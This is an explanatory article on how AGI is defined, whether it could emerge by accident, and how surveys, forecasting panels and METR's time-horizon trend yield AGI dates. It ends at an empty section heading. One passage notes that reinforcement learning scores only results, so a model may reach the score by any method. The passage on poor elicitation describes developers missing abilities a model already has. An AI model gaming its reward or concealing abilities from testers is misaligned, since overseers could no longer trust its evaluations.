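# Near-Term AGI Forecasts and Whether AGI Could Be Developed by Accident

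## What counts as AGI, and what "accidental" would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that performs at or above human level across most cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every human player is not AGI, because it can only play chess. Mark Gubrud coined the term in a 1997 paper on military technology. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book (Burnell, Yamamori et al., *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026).

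Several developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have made AGI their stated goal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Forecasters looking at the same systems can disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, partly because they define it differently. A separate question is whether AGI, or some ability on the way to it, could arrive without anyone intending it. The answer also depends on what counts as AGI, and on how developers make their models.

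### The main definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The words "most" and "work" are open to interpretation, since much paid work is physical. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that it did not have physical work in mind. They also object that some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that focus more on the present and less on a future AGI.

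Other economic definitions are based on money rather than abilities. *AGI*, by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, lists two: $100 billion in profits, and 10% growth in world GDP. METR's own usage is closer to the charter's, reserving the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects that last months.

Surveys of AI researchers use a higher bar. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. The core of that wording comes from the first survey in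 the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). A second group of respondents estimated the date of full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The estimates for the two milestones were about seventy years apart, although a machine that can do every task should also be able to fill every occupation.

These definitions are best taken from the surveys themselves, because a later report pairs one survey's definition with another's dates. Müller and Bostrom used the name HLMI for something easier to achieve than Grace and colleagues did. In their questionnaire, printed in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey that first appeared in 2016, it means a machine that is no worse than a typical person at "most human professions". This definition has "most" where Grace and colleagues' has "every", and it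 has no condition about cost. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give this easier definition alongside the dates from Grace and colleagues' survey. They also write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, which Grace and colleagues told their respondents to leave out. Language models drafted most of the RAND report's text, and the researchers checked it. Anyone relying on that report would think the dates were for a less capable machine than the one respondents were asked about.

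Google DeepMind's researchers prefer a scale to a single line. Morris and colleagues rate a system by its performance and by its generality, which is either narrow or general. Morris (2024), in *Levels of AGI*, gives the steps of performance:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
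- Virtuoso, later renamed Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than all humans

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. It must be able to learn new skills but does not have to perform physical tasks. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" best fits most earlier ideas of AGI, while OpenAI's charter corresponds to the Exceptional level, two levels higher. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone, whereas the charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. One weakness of the scheme is that it divides systems only into "narrow" and "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this division as too coarse and proposed five degrees of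 generality.

A third family of definitions draws on tests of human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted domains, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and a system counts as AGI if it scores 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning from new experience. Newer models have since appeared, so the 57% does not describe today's best systems. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score, because a system could score 90% and still have something like amnesia.

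Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed a similar test in March 2026, with ten cognitive faculties and no single total. They would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, while Morris and colleagues would compare it only with people who have the skill in question. This choice can change the result, because a system that drafts contracts better than most people who finished secondary school may still be worse than the median lawyer.

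The last milestone is what Hendrycks and colleagues call "Recursive AI", a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input and so produce markedly better AI systems. They treat it as distinct from AGI, and it could come before or after AGI. Forecasters watch it closely because of a possible feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a narrower milestone, the automated coder, which is reached when a developer would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones.

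### One imagined system

Suppose a developer finishes a system called Clerk. Clerk writes software, keeps accounts, drafts contracts and analyses markets better than most professionals, works for days without supervision, and costs less than they do. It has no body. It can learn a new method during a job, but it forgets everything when the job ends. It runs AI experiments competently once a researcher has decided what to investigate, but it makes poor choices when it has to pick the topic itself.

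| Definition | Is Clerk AGI, or past the milestone? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, if "work" means desk work | Yes | It outperforms people at most of that work, unsupervised |
| OpenAI's charter, if "work" means all paid work | Doubtful | It cannot build, nurse or drive |
| HLMI | No | "Every task" includes physical ones |
| Full automation of labour | No | Surgeons and truck drivers keep their jobs |
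| Competent AGI | Arguable | It beats the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks but does not keep new skills |
| Ten-domain score | No | Zero on long-term memory storage caps the score at 90% |
| Automation of AI research | No | People still choose the questions |

The people in this example agree about what Clerk can do but not about whether it counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) traces such disagreements to phrases like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which don't specify which humans, which tasks, or under what conditions. The paper tests the claim that the AI of 2024 and 2025 was already AGI against five families of definitions, and only the performance-based family supports it. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the exercise illustrates the problem but does not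 measure it. The same disagreement appears in press coverage from 2026. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, observes that AI met some older definitions years ago and still falls short of others.

Researchers also differ on whether to count the software added to a model when judging its abilities. Suppose an engineer gives Clerk a file where it writes notes at the end of each job and reads them at the start of the next. Hendrycks and colleagues regard comparable workarounds, such as feeding a model very long texts in place of a memory, as "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They accept the awkward consequence that the intelligence people attribute to a model then depends on the software around it.

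### Three dates

Even people who agree on a definition of AGI may be forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date an ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from the date it is widely used and the date it measurably changes the economy or national security. Clerk might finish training in one year, reach most offices two years later, and have no visible effect on productivity statistics for another ten. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

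The gaps can be long. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but reaching many users is only the second of these dates. Sarma and colleagues add that capable AI might shorten the gaps by helping with its own deployment.

HLMI, full automation of labour and the DeepMind levels all concern the first date, because they depend on what a machine could do. Profit and GDP targets require large-scale use. The first date often matters most for safety, since a dangerous ability can do harm before many people have access to it. It is also the hardest to observe from outside, and perhaps from inside. Benchmarks establish narrow skills, but Sarma and colleagues doubt that laboratory tests can always confirm broad ones.

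### How a developer makes a model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training sets those values. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data. It receives a passage, assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each word or fragment of a word), and the training program then nudges the parameters so that the word that really came next becomes more probable. Over a text of T words, the quantity that training reduces is

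loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(word t | all earlier words)

A model that gives the correct word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, while a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11. The formula has no term for arithmetic, translation or law, but models learn these skills because they help with prediction. To continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is", a model must have stored a fact about Australia. Musser notes that next-word prediction requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

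The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program, a person or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The developer can target particular skills, for example by setting programming problems and rewarding code that passes the tests. However, the score usually depends only on the result, so the model can use any method that achieves it, and habits the model learns on one kind of problem may carry over to others.

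Finally, the developer or a customer puts the model in a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A model that would otherwise answer only once can then run a program it has written, read the error message and try again. Burnell and colleagues compare the effect to giving a person a calculator.

The developer therefore chooses the data, the objective and the scale of training, and later the practice tasks and the tools. It never selects exactly which abilities the model will have, and it learns what they are by testing the finished model.

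### Three senses of "accidental"

The simplest kind of accident is an ability the developer did not intend. For example, a company might train a model on web pages to sell as a writing assistant, then learn from a customer that it plays passable chess because some of those pages contained the moves of chess games. Morris and colleagues note that people often associate AGI with "emergent" properties, meaning capabilities the developer did not explicitly anticipate. Researchers also use "emergent ability" more strictly, for an ability that smaller models lack, larger models have, and extrapolation from the smaller models would not have predicted. The chess ability might surprise the company but not be emergent in this stricter sense, if the scores of its earlier models could have been used to predict it.

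A general system could also come together from separate parts without an overall plan. For example, one company might release a model that is good at planning, another might sell a database for storing notes, and a hobbyist might publish a program that lets models operate a web browser. A delivery firm might connect the three to answer complaints, then discover that the combined system can also do its payroll, its purchasing and most other office jobs it is given. Each maker would have built its part for a purpose, but none would have had reason to test the combination. Burnell and colleagues observe that current AI systems already use tools and may call on other AI systems.

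In the remaining sense, a system crosses a threshold without its developer noticing. For example, a developer that wants a model able to complete a month-long research project might test its new model with clumsy instructions and too little computing time, and record a failure. Six months later, a customer with a better harness gets the same model to succeed. The developer intended the model to have this ability, and the model already had it when tested, but the developer missed it because of poor elicitation, which is the effort to make a model show the most it can do in a test.

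The likelihood of such an oversight depends on the definition. A company would be very unlikely to miss $100 billion in profits. "Competent AGI" would be easier to miss, because it requires matching the median skilled person on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues concede that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tests. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues still found large gaps in the available tests, including those for learning, attention and social cognition.

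Companies are spending fortunes to build AGI, and OpenAI states in its charter that it will try to build AGI directly. AGI would therefore not be an accident in the sense that nobody wanted it. The other three meanings could still apply to any particular ability or date, because a developer that wants AGI has not chosen which abilities come first, what outsiders will connect to its model, or when its own tests will catch up with the model's abilities. The order of abilities alone can matter a great deal. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning, and a developer could end up with that system while aiming for both.

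## Asking experts and forecasters for a date

One way to estimate when AGI will arrive is to ask people who work on AI, or people with a record of accurate forecasting. The research project AI Impacts surveys AI researchers, the Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts and practised forecasters, and the website Metaculus lets anyone enter a forecast. Their most recent dates for a 50% chance of AGI arriving range from 2028 to 2098. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from how the questions are worded and how the organisers combine the answers.

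### How a survey produces a date

AI Impacts has asked researchers the same core questions four times since 2016. In the October 2023 round, Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Suppose a respondent with the first version answers 5, 20 and 50 years. Those three points leave open what the person thinks about year 12. Grace and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth rising curve to each respondent's points, from a family called the gamma distribution, and averaged the heights of all N curves in every year:

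group probability by year t = (1/N) × Σ (respondent i's probability by year t)

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. If one respondent's curve is at 90% in 2047 and another's is at 10%, the average is 50% and their combined date is 2047, although neither respondent puts the chance by that year at 50%.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these steps matter. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put that chance at 99.98%. Even so, the group result barely changed when Adamczewski used curves that match every point exactly.

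The choice of average makes more difference. Averaging probabilities gives nearly the same result whether a sceptic answers 1% or 0.1%. Averaged with a colleague's 10%, the first answer gives 5.5% and the second 5.05%. Averaging the years would be worse, because Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, and one such answer would outweigh all the others. Adamczewski took the median respondent's probability in each year and combined the answers on HLMI with those on full automation of labour. His curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. With the original averaging, the curve for full automation of labour alone reaches 20% in 2051 and does not reach 80% until 2843.

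Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is the better choice as "very low", so his date of 2073 is not a correction of the published dates. He recommends quoting two points on the curve because a single year doesn't show how uncertain the respondents are.

### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The respondents had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian business news site, gives the forecast dates. The table compares them with the dates from earlier rounds, which Grace and colleagues report. Each date is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%.

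| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Of the 2023 respondents, 1,714 gave usable answers on HLMI and 774 on full automation of labour. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues also widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the original two answered much like the rest, so the wider sample does not explain the change.

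The gap in the last column is harder to explain, since any machine that counts as HLMI should also be able to fill every occupation. Grace and colleagues put the two questions to different, randomly assigned groups, so the second group is unlikely to have been that much more sceptical than the first.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questionnaires. Only the people forecasting HLMI were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people forecasting full automation first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well choose a later date for all jobs. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi suspects that respondents had not thought very hard about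 the question. He asks whether they really expect machines that do everything better than people to sit unused for generations.

The two questions produce different years, which shows that researchers have no settled view of when machines will match people. At least one of the dates is decades away from what a careful respondent would say. A poll's usual margin of error does not cover this problem, because it shrinks as more people answer while the effect of the wording remains.

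Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are given fixed years or fixed probabilities. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. The published 2047 is a blend of these two dates, roughly 2040 and 2057. Even the 34-year figure was shorter than the previous year's combined forecast of 37 years, so the shift towards earlier dates was larger than the effect of the question format.

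Grace and colleagues also estimated the timing indirectly. They asked respondents what share of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then extended that rate forward. The median was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This gives the earlier date some support, although the method assumes a constant rate of progress and covers one area at a time.

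Surveys may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field, as Sarma and colleagues note. In 2023 Grace and colleagues tried to limit this by keeping the invitation vague and offering $50, and 15% of the people they reached took part. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so the survey did not mainly attract people with a particular interest in the subject. In the 2024 round, 10% replied, and the bias is probably in the opposite direction. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading developers are under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it draws its list.

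The 2024 answers were also more than 18 months old when they appeared. Cybernews, a news site, ran a more recent but much smaller poll of 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years, but 52.4% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough. With so few respondents, the poll is weak evidence about the field, but it shows that a definition without "every task" in it can draw much earlier answers.

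### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Members take the surveys seriously. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes per survey across the first three, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a few years, and it is unclear how well that skill carries over to forecasting technology decades ahead.

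In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI directly and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The paper defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

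Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median expert answered 80%. Panelists then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be a mistake to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, because the year applies only to futures in which AGI arrives this century. The overall chance is the product of the two answers:

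0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 by 2050

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the second answer reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065, so the comparable median is around 2057.

These products are only approximate, because the expert in the middle on the first question need not be in the middle on the second. Imagine a panel of three:

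| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 24% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' overall chances is 24%. With other answers, the product could be too low instead. An exact figure requires multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

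The panel's question is also indirect, because it concerns what panelists will agree on. This lets the institute settle a question that no test can settle, but panelists have to predict opinions as well as machines. Someone might believe that AGI will exist in 2045 and also that half the panel will refuse to call it that until 2055. According to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after critics found an error involving a similar question, which asked panelists to predict one another's views. Another critic, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*, faulted the survey design for a question that offered slow, moderate and rapid progress to 2030 but no "none of these" option.

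A standing panel has the advantage of tracking the same people over time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) warns that a group's date can move simply because different people are answering. The institute asked in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale in which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

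The same post tracks individual forecasters who have published several dates for AGI. Most of those who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, but all of those who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. A person's forecast one year can therefore be a poor guide to their forecast the next year.

### Metaculus

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks for the date on which a single system will pass four tests. The system must pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It must score at least 90% on a set of sentences whose pronouns can only be resolved with common sense, and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must also learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore every room, in less than 100 hours of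 play.

A second question, on the "first general AI system", sets harder tests. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio and uses judges instructed to expose the machine, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site. It must also assemble a complicated model car by following the assembly instructions, answer exam questions across many academic subjects, and solve interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

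In late July 2026 the median forecast was 23 August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. Grace and colleagues record that the median for the general system moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. The forecast for the weakly general system has instead moved later. At the end of August 2025 it was 19 April 2027, about 20 months away, and eleven months later it was 25 months away.

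AI systems improved a great deal in those eleven months, so the later date is odd if the question measures only ability. The question's wording may partly explain the shift, because someone must develop the system, test it and announce the result. No company has much reason to test its newest model on an old video game and a pronoun quiz, so forecasters also have to predict whether anyone will run the tests.

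Metaculus needs tests like these because it can't close a question unless someone can check the answer. But the tests measure something narrower than AGI. A system could pass every test for the "general" system and still be unable to run a month-long audit. The imagined system Clerk, which outperforms most professionals at desk work, would fail because it has no hands to build the car. A user raised the first of these problems in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, noting that a rigid model unable to develop new capabilities for itself might still count. Traders there put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%, but there were only seven of them, betting play money.

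Metaculus' 2032 and the expert panel's 2050 differ partly because their criteria differ. The panel's criteria require a system to beat a top-decile professional in every desk occupation, while Metaculus requires four demonstrations. The forecasters also differ because anyone can join Metaculus, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the criteria.

### How well such forecasts have done

We can check older predictions whose dates have passed and shorter-term forecasts by the same kinds of people, but nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2047.

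*How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, is the best-known study of old predictions. It examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Expert predictions closely resembled those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed. Critics of expert polls still cite research from 2012. For example, Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* reports a finding from that year that experts' long-range predictions were no more accurate than the public's, alongside a comment by Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University that such polls lack a good track record.

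The 95 predictions are a poor sample, though. They came from people who had chosen to make a public statement, and someone who expects AGI in 200 years has little reason to announce it. This selection effect alone could produce a cluster at 15 to 25 years. The predictors also meant different things by human-level AI. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012, so the comparison could show that experts and non-experts gave similar answers, but not which group was right.

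The AI Impacts surveys avoid the first of these problems, because AI Impacts chose whom to ask. In 2016 the HLMI date was 45 years off, and at the end of 2024 it was 18 years off. The expected wait fell by 27 years in eight years, so the results do not fit the old joke that AGI is always 20 years away. Researchers changed their minds substantially, and by their own later judgement their 2016 date was much too late.

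Most forecasts that have come due underestimated AI progress. In an earlier tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how well models would score by June 2025 on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that models reached, and superforecasters underestimated progress by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Events with a 21% probability do happen about one time in five, and the three misses are not independent because scores on the tests tend to rise together. But the institute found a similar error in a biosecurity study, where most of the experts had expected AI to cross one important threshold in 2030 or later, and it had done so in early 2025.

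The 2026 panel predicted the longest software task, measured by how long it would take a skilled human, that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The longest such task was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR, which runs the test, added a model that reached 3.1 hours, while the survey was still open.

AI Impacts asked about 18 specific tasks in both 2016 and 2023, and the later respondents gave later dates for 15 of them. Researchers seem to have been too hopeful about many particular skills, even while they were too cautious about HLMI. Scoring these forecasts exactly is difficult because AI Impacts calls a task feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. For example, respondents in 2023 gave at least even odds that AI could build a complete payment-processing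 website by 2028, but people may still disagree about whether a given site counts.

Mathematics may be the clearest case of experts misjudging the order in which AI would gain abilities. Respondents in 2023 thought AI would write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical manuscripts by an AI model. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) cites the announcement in discussing fears within the profession. If mathematicians accept even a modest share of the proofs, the theorems will have come decades earlier than the respondents expected.

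The hardest version of this question concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In a 2025 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Sarma and colleagues report, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040 and another quarter gave it 30%. In September 2026 OpenAI made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the problems. Its October collection includes a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is another. OpenAI says results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. The Clay institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so no claim from 2026 can win a prize before late 2028.

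## Extending measured trends

Another way to estimate when AGI will arrive is to test each new model on the same kind of task, plot the results over time and extend the trend. The best-known trend is in the time horizon, a measure METR introduced in 2025. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Futures Project, which uses time horizons in its own forecasting model, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports. If the trend continues, models will be able to complete month-long software tasks with a success rate of about half between early 2027 and early 2028. That would be a large change, but it would not be AGI. The tasks in METR's tests are already too short to check whether the trend is continuing.

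### From tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method. It uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. One task, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Another, which takes 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program that converts it. A third, which takes eight hours, is to make software for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

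They then hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and timed them doing the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours (√(1 × 4)). They had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves. Each model, running in a harness, then attempted each task about eight times.

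Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. To find the length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, the formula gives an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for a ten-hour task.

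The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon:

log h = a + b × (release date)

A straight line with slope b on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, with a doubling time of log 2 / b. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust the slope more than any single model's horizon because, if their tasks are unusually easy for AI, every measured horizon would be too long but the slope would change little.

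A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which models usually finish several times faster. The model's even odds of success are an average across such tasks, and its odds on a particular task may be much higher or lower. According to METR's regularly updated tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

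### The series so far

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
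| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows come from METR's January update (METR, 2026), which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newer models may be slightly high. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month or two of progress.

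The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. METR gives 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The estimate also depends on the tasks used. With the old suite, the figure since 2023 was 165 days. It fell to 131 mainly because the new tasks lowered GPT-4's horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new suite is better but says it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

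People who know the data well have underestimated the pace. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), who had joined METR, called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

### Extending the line to a month

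Kwa and colleagues extended their line to one month of work, or 167 hours, because new employees often start to be useful after about that long. From Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours, this takes

log₂(167 / 16) = 3.4 doublings

The table shows how many days that takes at each of METR's doubling times, starting from 16 hours and from the two ends of the model's confidence interval.

| Doubling time | Starting from 55 hours | Starting from 16 hours | Starting from 8.5 hours |
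|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 140 days | 300 days | 380 days |
| 131 days | 210 days | 440 days | 560 days |
| 196 days | 310 days | 660 days | 840 days |

Counted from March 2026, the dates in the middle column are January 2027, June 2027 and January 2028. Dates across the whole table range from August 2026 to July 2028, and uncertainty about the starting point affects them about as much as uncertainty about the rate. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was mid-2029, or around 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued.

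An employer might want a model that succeeds more than half the time. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 3.1 hours and would have to double 5.8 times to reach 167 hours. If it doubles every four months, close to the rate the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026, it would reach 167 hours in about 23 months, in February 2028.

Neither calculation gives a date for AGI. Kwa and colleagues borrow the term "1-month AGI" from the researcher Richard Ngo, who used it for an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month to do a task. They stress that their own forecast covers only software and research tasks, so a model could fulfill that forecast and still be poor at most other cognitive work.

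METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for the same trend in other areas, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, although much of the data was weaker. METR's tracker reports similar exponential growth in those areas but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Suppose a model reaches 167 hours in software while its horizon for some other office skill is 100 times shorter, at 1.7 hours. That skill is 6.6 doublings behind, so it would take 1.6 years to reach 167 hours at the fastest of the three rates and 3.6 years at the slowest.

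The task times also measure how long the work takes a newcomer. Kwa and colleagues tested some models on real tasks from METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 167 hours might take an established employee 9 to 33 hours.

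Nobody has agreed what horizon would count as AGI. Moving the target from a month to a year adds 3.6 doublings, which would take between 10 months and almost two years. Kwa and colleagues note that AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. Horizons also don't measure some abilities that certain definitions of AGI require. The imagined system Clerk, for example, might complete every task in METR's suite and still retain nothing when the job ends.

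### Where the measurement breaks down

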